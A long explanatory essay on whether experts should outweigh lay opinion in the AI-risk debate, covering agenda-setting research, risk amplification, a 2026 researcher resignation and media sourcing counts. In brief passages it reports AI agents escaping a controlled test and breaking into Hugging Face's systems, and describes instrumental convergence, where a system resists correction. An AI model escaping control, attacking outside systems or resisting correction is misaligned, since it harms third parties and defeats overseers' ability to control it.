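# Media attention, public opinion and the weight of expertise in the debate over AI risk

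## What is the argument for giving experts more weight on AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, ranging from misuse and accidents to loss of human control. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated risks from a catalogue of 1,725, grouped into seven domains that include discrimination, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use and failures of the systems themselves.

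The most extreme AI risks are existential, meaning that they threaten human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might bring this about. People might cause a catastrophe with AI, either deliberately, for example by making a biological weapon, or by accident. Alternatively, a system far more capable than humans might pursue a goal that its makers had specified badly. Such a system would have a reason to resist correction, because staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

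People who work on AI disagree widely about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yet *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) quotes Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a machine-learning pioneer, who puts it at effectively zero.

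Editors and podcast hosts also ask for the views of many people who have never done research on AI. Whether those views should count as much as a specialist's is a question of expert weighting, which means giving some people's judgments more influence than others' because of their knowledge or past accuracy.

### Yampolskiy's comparison with cancer

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, argued for giving experts more weight by comparing AI safety with medicine. He wrote that we listen to oncologists about cancer and feel fine about ignoring business executives and lawyers, yet people happily consider the opinions of "professional atheists", web developers and psychologists on AI safety. For these, he cited Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society; Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer who gave a 2016 talk against the idea of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability); and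 the psychologist Steven Pinker.

The comparison takes up only a few lines of a paper that mainly classifies doubts about AI risk and the people who hold them. Yampolskiy calls the people in his examples non-experts because they lack formal training in AI safety. He complains that anyone who has seen *The Terminator* seems to feel qualified to join in, and says this happens on both sides, though his named examples are all sceptics. He discusses professional sceptics under a separate heading, and thinks their habit of questioning everything leads them to treat superintelligence as one more dubious claim.

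Yampolskiy's more surprising category is "wrong experts", which includes most of the AI profession. AI researchers work on building or understanding AI systems, in any branch of the field, while AI safety researchers study how such systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. He argues that skill in AI research does not bring skill in AI safety. In his analogy, someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. By his reasoning, a distinguished computer vision specialist who dismisses AI risk is speaking outside their expertise.

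Other commentators have not read the literature, whatever their background, or have met only weak versions of the arguments. It is reasonable to ask critics to read what they criticise, but it matters who chooses the reading. Two of the three books Yampolskiy cites at this point carry his own name, and he co-wrote the survey paper he recommends beside them.

The last group is people with a financial interest. Researchers and executives whose salaries, reputations and stock options depend on unhindered AI development will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. Yampolskiy compares them to the tobacco companies that told the public for years that cigarettes were safe.

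Some evidence supports the category of wrong experts. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, asking how familiar they were with various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Field took the statements from objections that AI experts had raised in earlier interviews and sorted them using Yampolskiy's categories. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew least about such concepts were also the least worried. This fits the claim that many AI researchers dismiss a subject they have not studied, but it fits equally well with the possibility that people who find the worry far-fetched see no point in reading about it. The sample is also weak, because only about a tenth of the people Field approached replied, and safety researchers made up roughly 9% of those who did,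 most of them from a single fellowship programme.

The categories can help a listener who is unable to check a sceptic's claim decide whom to trust, but they do not show that the sceptic is wrong. For example, Shermer, as quoted by Yampolskiy, objects that doomsday scenarios depend on a long chain of conditions, and that the failure of any one of them would stop the catastrophe. This is a claim about probability, and its truth does not depend on whether a magazine publisher or a professor of computer science makes it.

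Yampolskiy does not apply them entirely consistently, either. He passes on advice that anyone introducing the public to AI risk should mention credible people who have spoken about it, such as Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Bill Gates. Russell is an AI researcher, but Hawking was a physicist, and Gates is a business executive, the sort of person whose views on cancer we supposedly ignore. Yampolskiy answers the complaint that many safety researchers do not write code by saying that nobody needs to work in a laboratory to understand the danger of biological weapons. He also suggests letting "impartial juries of non-peers", meaning scientists from outside the field, judge disputed claims. This proposal is easier to reconcile with the rest of his argument, since jurors weigh evidence that others bring, but it implies that capable outsiders can judge the matter once someone has explained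 it to them.

### An interested witness

Yampolskiy's paper is openly a piece of advocacy, and he discloses his own stake in the subject. In his acknowledgements he says that, as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished, and he adds, half joking, that as a human being he also has an interest in not being exterminated. He wants safety researchers to be uncompromising, raises the idea of a temporary moratorium on human-level AI, and thinks AI researchers are not frightened enough. His position had not softened by April 2026, when he told the talk show *Triggernometry* that "We don't have enough fear" and recommended not building superintelligence at all (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026).

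He was right to disclose this, and it does not make the argument wrong. But if a stake in the outcome is a reason to discount the views of an AI company's engineers, it must also be some reason to discount the views of people whose grants and standing depend on the danger being real, even though the sums involved are very different.

### Who may judge: the 2023 survey

Two years later, in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a much longer survey with the same main title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) returned to the question of who is qualified. This time the doubts were about their own side's qualifications. LeCun had remarked that most people who worry about a superintelligent system removing its own safeguards are "not themselves A.I. researchers, or even computer scientists". Others had claimed that the opinions that matter come from the engineers who build and test the products. Ambartsoumean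 and Yampolskiy reject all this as gatekeeping and authority bias. They say that people who write code have blind spots and that a wider range of participants would help.

In the same section, however, they say that computer scientists and engineers "are not automatically AI Safety experts". They borrow the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne's term *epistemic trespassing*, which describes experts in one field who pass judgment in another and assume their skills carry over. They propose that safety experts should assess AI researchers' claims about safety, and that the researchers should adjust their confidence based on the findings.

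The fairer reading of this argument is that anyone may speak, but the weight given to their views should depend on their knowledge of the particular question. This is a better position than the cancer comparison alone suggests, because it does not silence anyone. An uncharitable reading is that it replaces AI researchers with AI safety researchers as gatekeepers. The argument also places a great deal of trust in safety researchers. In their survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report the suggestion that the deeper arguments about AI risk may reach only people whom the introductory ones have already persuaded. They think this may help explain why so many public objections are poor. But it would also produce a selection effect, because the people who enter the field would already lean one way, and agreement among safety researchers would then be weaker evidence than it looks.

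Opponents of catastrophe warnings can use the same reasoning. *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a University of Washington press release, argues that the technology leaders who issue such warnings lack the relevant training and have a conflict of interest because they work in the industry. Yampolskiy makes both of these complaints himself.

### The argument in four premises

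Yampolskiy never sets the argument out in steps. To do so, it helps to have two more terms. An opinion-holder is anyone who would state a view on AI risk if asked, whatever the view rests on. Lay opinion is the view of someone with no training or research record in the matter being judged. The argument then runs:

1. Media attention enlarges the pool of opinion-holders on AI risk beyond the people who know the subject.
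2. In medicine, people rightly discount lay opinion.
3. AI risk is like medicine in the respect that makes the discount right.
4. We can tell who the experts on AI risk are.

Therefore public debate about AI risk should give experts more weight, and lay opinion less, than it does now.

Yampolskiy only hints at the premise about the media, in his remark about *The Terminator*. Swoboda and colleagues come closer to stating it when they observe that criticism of existential risk gets extensive coverage in interviews, opinion pieces and social media, while hardly any scholarly work develops it. Unlike him, they reconstruct three of the popular objections as formal arguments and test the premises, without asking whether the people who made them had the right to. A listener with the time and ability to do the same has less need to weight opinions by expertise.

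The conclusion needs all four premises. If media coverage had not enlarged the pool of people with opinions on AI risk, and only people who knew the subject held them, there would be no surplus of lay opinion to correct, and weighting by expertise would change the debate little. If the pool had grown for some other reason, there would still be a case for weighting, but the complaint about the media would be mistaken. The argument also needs the premise about medicine, because it extends an accepted practice from medicine to AI risk. That extension fails if AI risk lacks whatever makes the practice right in medicine, so [whether the reason does carry over](#) needs its own examination.

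Advice to trust the experts cannot guide anyone if nobody can tell who the experts are. LeCun's admirers will trust engineers, Yampolskiy's will trust safety researchers, and both groups will be following the advice as they understand it.

A test of expertise is easy enough to write. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* admitted people with two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk, and for most of its questions had them rate only the areas they knew. Whether people who pass such a test have better judgment is disputed.

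If all four premises are true, they support giving experts' views on AI risk more weight. They don't establish how dangerous AI is, and experts may disagree about that.

### Fact, forecast and value

The word "opinion" hides a further difficulty, because it covers three kinds of question that call for different kinds of competence.

Some of these questions are about present facts, such as whether an existing AI system can propose new chemical weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a system designed to find medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The comparison with oncology looks strong here, because chemists can examine the output and a lawyer's hunch about it is worth very little.

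Others are forecasts, the best-known being the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from 0% (LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano) to almost 100% (Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety). It describes them as guesstimates because history offers no precedent or close analogy. Knowledge of AI surely helps with such a question, but it is less clear how much, since people who have all spent decades on the subject give estimates at opposite ends of the scale.

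Some questions about AI risk are questions of value. Suppose AI makes society richer on average but leaves many workers worse off. Whether that calls for urgent government action depends partly on what the winners owe the losers, and knowing how the technology works doesn't by itself give someone special authority on that.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to see which kinds of question divide them. They used separate categories for definitions and for beliefs about cause and effect, which can bear on present facts or on forecasts. On existential risk, causal beliefs made up about 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, present facts 19% and values 11%. LeCun and Yampolskiy fit this pattern. Both regard extinction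 as unacceptable and they agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how gradually powerful AI will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

These figures are based on language models' classification of what podcast guests said, and the models often had to infer values that guests left unstated. The public may disagree about other things. Still, the figures suggest that disagreement over existential risk is mostly about forecasts and mechanisms. Expertise should count for something on those questions, but nobody can yet check the answers.

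Yampolskiy's list of objections mixes factual claims, such as "superintelligence is impossible," with value judgments, such as the view that it would be good if more advanced beings replaced humanity. Someone could hold this view without misreading any evidence about AI. Yampolskiy replies that most of humanity does not support it. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that facts are not subject to a vote and that the views of most AI researchers would be irrelevant even if all of them agreed. But on whether humanity should be replaced, he appeals to majority opinion. He makes a similar appeal in the 2026 interview, when he asks whether eight billion people have agreed to the experiment.

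## How does media attention give people an opinion on AI risk?

Media attention can increase the number of people with an opinion on AI risk only if coverage reaches people who would otherwise not think about the subject and leaves them with something to say when asked. Communication researchers have studied both steps for decades, though mostly in relation to elections and industrial hazards.

### From coverage to a survey answer

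Agenda-setting is the effect that the amount of media coverage of a subject has on how important people think it is. The term comes from McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, a 1972 paper on the 1968 US presidential election. McCombs and Shaw asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not firmly chosen a candidate, what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. During the same weeks, they measured how prominently nine newspapers, magazines and television networks covered each issue. The voters' priorities matched the coverage almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.967 for major stories, where 1 would be a perfect match.

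That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It is a correlation across issues rather than people, and the paper's tables list only five issues, so a high value is easier to get by chance. It also doesn't show who influenced whom. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlations did not prove an effect, but they pointed out that five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill, so the editors can hardly have been following the town's voters. Editors and voters may still both have been responding to the same events, especially the Vietnam War.

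Experiments avoided this problem. In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982), Iyengar, Peters and Kinder had residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watch several days of evening news that the researchers had secretly edited. People who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence came to rate defence as a more important problem than people who saw none did. Extra stories about pollution had a similar effect, but those about inflation did not, probably because viewers already considered inflation one of the most important problems.

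Coverage can make an issue seem important without giving people a view on it. McCombs and Shaw quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen's view that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Someone who has seen dozens of headlines about AI may call it a major problem but have no idea whether it could cause extinction.

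*Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field later moved from studying the prominence of issues to studying the attributes that coverage attaches to them. This brought it close to the study of framing, which is how the presentation of a subject changes people's judgement of it. In the classic demonstration, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 and to choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by only 22% when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

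In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller tried to explain how messages like these turn into answers to a pollster. He argued that on most issues people have a loose collection of "considerations", reasons for leaning one way or the other, rather than a finished opinion. They receive a message if they are paying enough attention, and accept it unless it clashes with their values and they know enough to notice the clash. When an interviewer asks a question, they base their answer on whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come to mind most easily.

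Suppose someone has five considerations about AI in mind, two of them alarming, and answers a question about AI risk based on whichever comes to mind first. If asked many times, this person would express worry 40% of the time. Two alarming news stories would add two more considerations, so that four of the seven were alarming and the figure rose to 57%. If the person then forgot the stories, it would drift back toward 40%.

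Zaller's evidence included a 1987 survey in which interviewers asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered questions about government policy. Many mentioned considerations on both sides, and those who did gave less consistent answers when interviewers returned to them later. Unlike people with a non-attitude, who have no settled view and make up an answer on the spot, Zaller's respondents had considerations to draw on but hadn't put them together into one view.

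His model also has a consequence for very big stories. The chance that a message changes someone's answer is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, given receipt)

People who follow politics closely hear almost every story but resist much of what they hear. People who ignore the news are easier to persuade, but few stories reach them. An ordinary story therefore has the most effect on people who pay moderate attention. When a story is covered so heavily that it reaches everyone, the people who know least about the subject should change their opinions most, because they resist it least. If Zaller is right, saturation coverage of AI risk would change lay opinion more than any other kind of coverage.

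An experiment published in 2017 by Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White tested whether coverage makes people speak up, which none of the research above did. They persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects, and picked the dates at random to compare weeks with and without the articles. Over the week after publication, the extra Twitter posts about each broad policy area added up to about 63% of a normal day's volume. This supports the premise fairly directly, although the experiment did not test coverage of AI risk and some of the people who posted may already have held their views.

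### How a warning grows as it travels

Most people hear about a hazard at third or fourth hand. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why some hazards that specialists consider minor cause enormous public concern. Their central metaphor is a stereo receiver. Information about a risk passes through "stations", such as the scientist who assesses it, the news media, campaign groups, public agencies and friends, and each station turns parts of the signal up or down before sending it on. The people at a station ignore most of what they receive, interpret the rest, attach values to it, discuss it with their peers and decide whether to act.

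The reactions then have further effects. Kasperson and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They thought the radiation it released was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater public opposition to nuclear power. The stations can also weaken a signal. Smoking and indoor radon were both well documented as causes of death, but they worried the public much less than the evidence warranted.

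Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is a "true" risk which society then distorts, so their account is not a theory of public overreaction. In their view, people reasonably care about things that a calculation of probability times harm leaves out, such as whether they chose the risk and whether they trust the institution in charge. They also called their work a framework and not yet a theory. It is hard to refute, because one can describe any level of concern afterwards as amplification or attenuation. *Social amplification of risk* made the framework more specific by testing it on 128 hazard events. It found that these social processes did much to shape the impact of an event, but that how much amplification occurred depended systematically on the characteristics of the risk.

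We can only tell whether the public has amplified a risk by comparing its reaction with a technical assessment, and the people who work on AI have not agreed on one for AI risk. The same public reaction counts as hysteria by LeCun's estimate and as complacency by Yampolskiy's.

Experiments have at least shown that information about a hazard changes as people pass it on. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a hazard and had each write a message for the next person in a chain. The messages became more negative along the chain, especially when the hazard inspired dread. Showing people the original information again did not correct the slant. Knowledge of the subject did reduce the effect, which modestly supports giving experts' views more weight, since it suggests that well-informed people are less likely to spread alarm.

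Social media has added stations and sped up the links between them. In 1988 a young researcher needed a journalist or publisher to warn the public, but now a phone is enough. The platforms decide who sees a post largely by predicting who will respond to it. An audit by Smitha Milli and colleagues, published in 2025, found that Twitter's ranking system favoured emotionally charged posts and hostility towards political opponents more than a chronological feed did.

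Claims can also spread because they are already popular. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Lichtenberg applies to AI risk what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible each time they hear it and so repeat it to others. He notes that the claim need not be false. True warnings spread this way as readily as false ones, so the size of a warning's audience is not evidence for or against it.

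### Earlier waves of attention

Public concern also tends to fade. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only specialists and interest groups worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who expect a quick solution. People gradually see how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay, and their interest declines because they get discouraged or bored, or because a newer problem arrives. In the last stage the issue gets less attention than at its peak but more than it had at the start, and it occasionally returns to the headlines.

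AI risk has gone through something like this more than once. In October 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon", and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it could end the human race. In January 2015 an open letter called for research on safe and beneficial AI. Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles up to 2016 and found that discussion of AI had been rising sharply since 2009 and had always been more optimistic than pessimistic, though fear of losing control of AI had grown in the later years.

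OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the second wave came within months. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express, the signatories included Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, while Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics objected that the letter neglected present misuse to focus on hypothetical threats. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and the short statement on extinction appeared the same month.

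Then interest in AI risk faded. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that talk of AI's opportunities had since displaced it. He regretted the shift because he believed the danger was closer in 2026 than it had been in 2023.

Lichtenberg's figures for resignations show how far attention had fallen. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, his post drew 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that the world was in peril, his post drew about one million views in two days.

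### September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

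Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman pointed out for CNN in *'Gambling with our lives'* that little of this was new. Coxon was not senior either, and had been at Anthropic for four months. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but feared it would.

His former colleagues made the story much bigger. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that night that Coxon was right. Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted him as putting the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and adding that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

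The number of views grew very fast. Axios reported over 110 million on 9 September in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million the next day. The highest count, 169 million on 13 September, comes from the blogger paddo in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) and is about 28 times the figure for Leike's post. One person who scrolls past a post several times can add several views, so these counts don't show how many people saw the posts. Some coverage confused views with people, as when PBS told its readers that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight.

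The message also changed, much as Kasperson and colleagues would expect. Coxon's thread was about what AI developers believe and how they behave, and the 10% estimate was Hubinger's. The Indian Express conflated the two men, reporting that a researcher had quit because he thought there was a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans.

Television took up the story within a day. In a PBS News Hour segment on 9 September, carried by Twin Cities PBS, the presenter Geoff Bennett interviewed Amrith Ramkumar, the reporter who had spoken exclusively to Coxon the day before. Coxon had given the *Wall Street Journal* its exclusive before he posted anything, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*. Within about a day he had a Wikipedia article and had spoken to *Wired* and *Time*. Fox News also interviewed him, according to The Daily Wire, which complained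 that the national coverage left out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. The campaign group Public Citizen used the resignation to criticise AI companies in *Concerns over AI Corporations' Safety Failures Reach Fever Pitch*, and the singer Sheryl Crow passed the warning on.

The response to Hubinger's sentence is a small example of framing, because people presented the same estimate in different ways. Axios found people treating it as a public-relations disaster or as deliberate fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market flotation. The computer scientist Cal Newport presented it as a threat, under the headline *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios itself compared it with a warning about air safety. Inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but passengers who heard the same number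 from Boeing's head of safety would take it as a reason to get off the plane.

Politicians responded within about two days. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", while Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. The American defence department rejected the warning, according to the headline of The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

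On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. He also proposed coordination among companies in democratic countries and, where possible, with authoritarian governments. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed.

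The governments that mattered most were less receptive. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw a Cold War plan to hold back China, in a passage that the Russian daily *Kommersant* translated for its world press review, *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества*.

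In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a *Los Angeles Times* columnist complained that almost every news website and cable show had covered AI risk. On 19 September the American public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, to the debate over it.

### Did opinion move?

Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September, and The Straits Times reported the results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Of those polled, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 39% said AI's effect on society was negative. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March.

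The three-point rise may be noise. The poll's margin of error was 3 percentage points, which means that a sample of this kind will usually land within 3 points of the answer that all American adults would give. The August figure has a margin as well, and a comparison between two polls inherits the uncertainty of both. If the August margin was also 3 points, the margin for the change is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

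A rise of 3 points is smaller than that. The true change could be anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Even if opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large more than one time in ten.

The same arithmetic suggests that the effect was not very large. After twelve days of saturation coverage, the share of Americans with a negative view of AI had probably risen by no more than about seven points. That is small compared with the jump in attention, from about a million views for Sharma's resignation to well over a hundred million for Coxon's. But the question was broad, about AI's effect on society now, so some people may have become much more worried about extinction without changing their answer.

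After twelve days of headlines, many people still had no opinion on AI, at least when the pollster allowed them to say that they weren't sure. Only 11% called AI's effect positive, and half of the sample was unsure or did not answer. On slowing AI down, 55% thought it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, leaving about a third without a view. The figure of 69% for those who had followed the news may be too high, because people overstate how much news they take in. In 2009, the political scientist Markus Prior compared surveys with audience measurements and found that the surveys exaggerated the audience for American network news about threefold on average.

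### Coverage or events?

Even a clear shift in the polls would not show that coverage caused it, because other events could also have caused it. Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown, the Hugging Face attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. When *Wired* asked Coxon why his warning had drawn attention when others had not, he credited the timing and cited these escapes.

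People had other reasons to be angry with the industry. Polls in February and March showed that public opinion had turned against new data centres. The Straits Times reported that by September noise from the sites was angering neighbours and putting pressure on politicians ahead of the midterm elections. Lichtenberg thinks that an audience already hostile to AI companies was easier to alarm. The public mood may therefore have influenced coverage, as well as coverage influencing the mood. McCombs and Shaw faced the same ambiguity in Chapel Hill.

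A columnist in *Der Spiegel*, quoted in Kommersant's review, wrote that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as publicity through fear. He took them seriously after swarms of AI agents carried out illegal attacks. The attacks themselves seem to have changed his mind, but he presumably learned of them from reports, like nearly everyone else, and those reports could differ a good deal. The *Los Angeles Times* columnist described the same Hugging Face incident as a human failure, because OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that would have prevented it.

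Almost nobody experiences AI risk in person, so the public learns about incidents only through media coverage. We can't tell from September 2026 how people would have reacted to the same incidents with half the headlines, or to the headlines alone, because the whole country was exposed to both at once and there was no comparison group.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the results of three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked them how worried they were. Headlines about catastrophic risks raised concern about those risks but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which worried participants more throughout.

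Reading about AI risk can make people more worried about it, even without a hacking incident. But Hoes and Gilardi measured the worry straight after people read the headlines, when Zaller's model predicts that recent messages will dominate their answers whether or not they have formed a lasting view. To find out whether they had, researchers would have to question the same people again weeks later, when AI risk was no longer in the headlines.

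## Who is heard when AI risk is in the news?

Since 2018, communication researchers have been counting whom journalists quote in stories about AI. Most of the quotes come from executives and scientists, and ordinary citizens hardly appear. None of the main counts has a separate category for AI safety researchers. These findings bear on the argument for expert weighting, which assumes that media attention gives a hearing to people who don't know the subject.

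### Executives and scientists

An early Reuters Institute count, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, covered eight months of AI news in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or initiatives from industry. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and academics 17%.

The academics were often close to industry too. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, published in 2019, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues took the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States, and searched 114 major news outlets for mentions of them. Of these 300 scholars, 49 had ties to industry. They received 18.3% of the academic citations but 64.8% of the news mentions. On average, a scholar with a company tie got about nine times as many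 mentions as one without:

(64.8 ÷ 49) / (35.2 ÷ 251) ≈ 9.4

After adjusting for citations, field, career length and gender, Brennen and colleagues put the ratio even higher, at about 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, though these estimates are very uncertain. Ten scholars in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the scholars received none.

The way reporters work is part of the explanation. Technology companies have large press offices, and journalists who are short of time go back to people who talk well. One tabloid reporter admitted building articles around quotes that someone else had gathered, so a scholar who appears in one story is likely to appear in several more. Media attention could also lead to company ties, because companies were hiring academics who were already famous.

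Citations measure standing in AI research, and Yampolskiy complains that such standing does not make someone an authority on safety. Citation counts therefore don't show that newspapers picked the wrong people to talk about danger. Two of the twelve most mentioned scholars were philosophers.

The most lopsided count comes from *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), which found that 67% of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Civil society organisations accounted for only 3.5% of the people mentioned. Barakat also noticed that the newspaper tended to call company insiders "AI experts", while one article described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". She doesn't report how many articles she read, so it is hard to know how precise the 67% is.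 A newspaper that covers AI largely as a business story will also naturally quote businesses.

In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues analysed 905 articles about text-generating AI that ten German newspapers published between November 2022 and April 2024. Of the 1,247 speakers quoted, 30% came from business, 30% came from science and 12% were politicians. Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman 32 times, together about 5% of the total.

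Lüders and colleagues then classified the speakers' expertise. Among the 730 to whom they could assign some, about 41% knew how to build AI systems, 25% offered ethical judgments, and only 20% could explain from research how the systems work and where they fail. The coders did not agree closely enough on these categories for the exact figures to be reliable. Still, readers of German newspapers apparently encountered many scientists but fairly few independent assessments of the technology itself. In the summer of 2023, about half of the business people quoted spoke as users of AI or as people affected by it, rather than as experts.

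Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, found a similar balance in 1,588 articles from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers. Their sample ends in November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations of AI, business people 13.4% and scientists 11.5%. With journalists excluded, business people supplied about 36% and scientists about 31%. Zai and colleagues also ran an automated count on the same coverage, which ranked politicians as the largest group, with 33% of voices, compared with 3% in the human coding. The software counted names that appeared as the subject of a sentence, whether or not the person had offered a view, so studies that rely on software alone deserve some suspicion.

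The newest figures come from CARMA, a media-measurement firm that advises companies on their reputations. It analysed 12,000 articles from 2025, and its *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* gives chief executives 43% of the leading commentator groups. Marketing-Interactive describes the same 43% as the executives' share of voices promoting the benefits of AI, a narrower group, so it is unclear what the 43% is a share of. For the first half of 2026, Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, puts executives at almost half of all commentators. CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries, who ranked academics as their most trusted source on AI and chief executives among the least trusted.

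| Count | Coverage | Share from business | Other voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, citing its 2018 study | Six British outlets | 33% of sources | Academics 17% |
| Zai and colleagues | Eight papers in four countries, 2020–22 | 36% of speakers other than journalists | Scientists 31% |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German papers, 2022–24 | 30% of quoted speakers | Scientists 30%, politicians 12% |
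| Barakat | *The New York Times*, early 2024 | 67% of people quoted | All other sectors 33% |
| Sanchis | 500 outlets, first half of 2026 | Almost half of commentators (chief executives alone) | Academics most trusted |

Between about a third and two thirds of the people quoted come from business, depending on the newspaper and the method. This complicates the complaint about media attention, because although coverage may well lead millions of people to form opinions, those opinions start from what executives and scientists tell reporters, and only rarely from what other lay people say. Executives' views are hard to weight by expertise, since some heads of AI companies are accomplished researchers, others are investors, and all of them have a great deal of money at stake.

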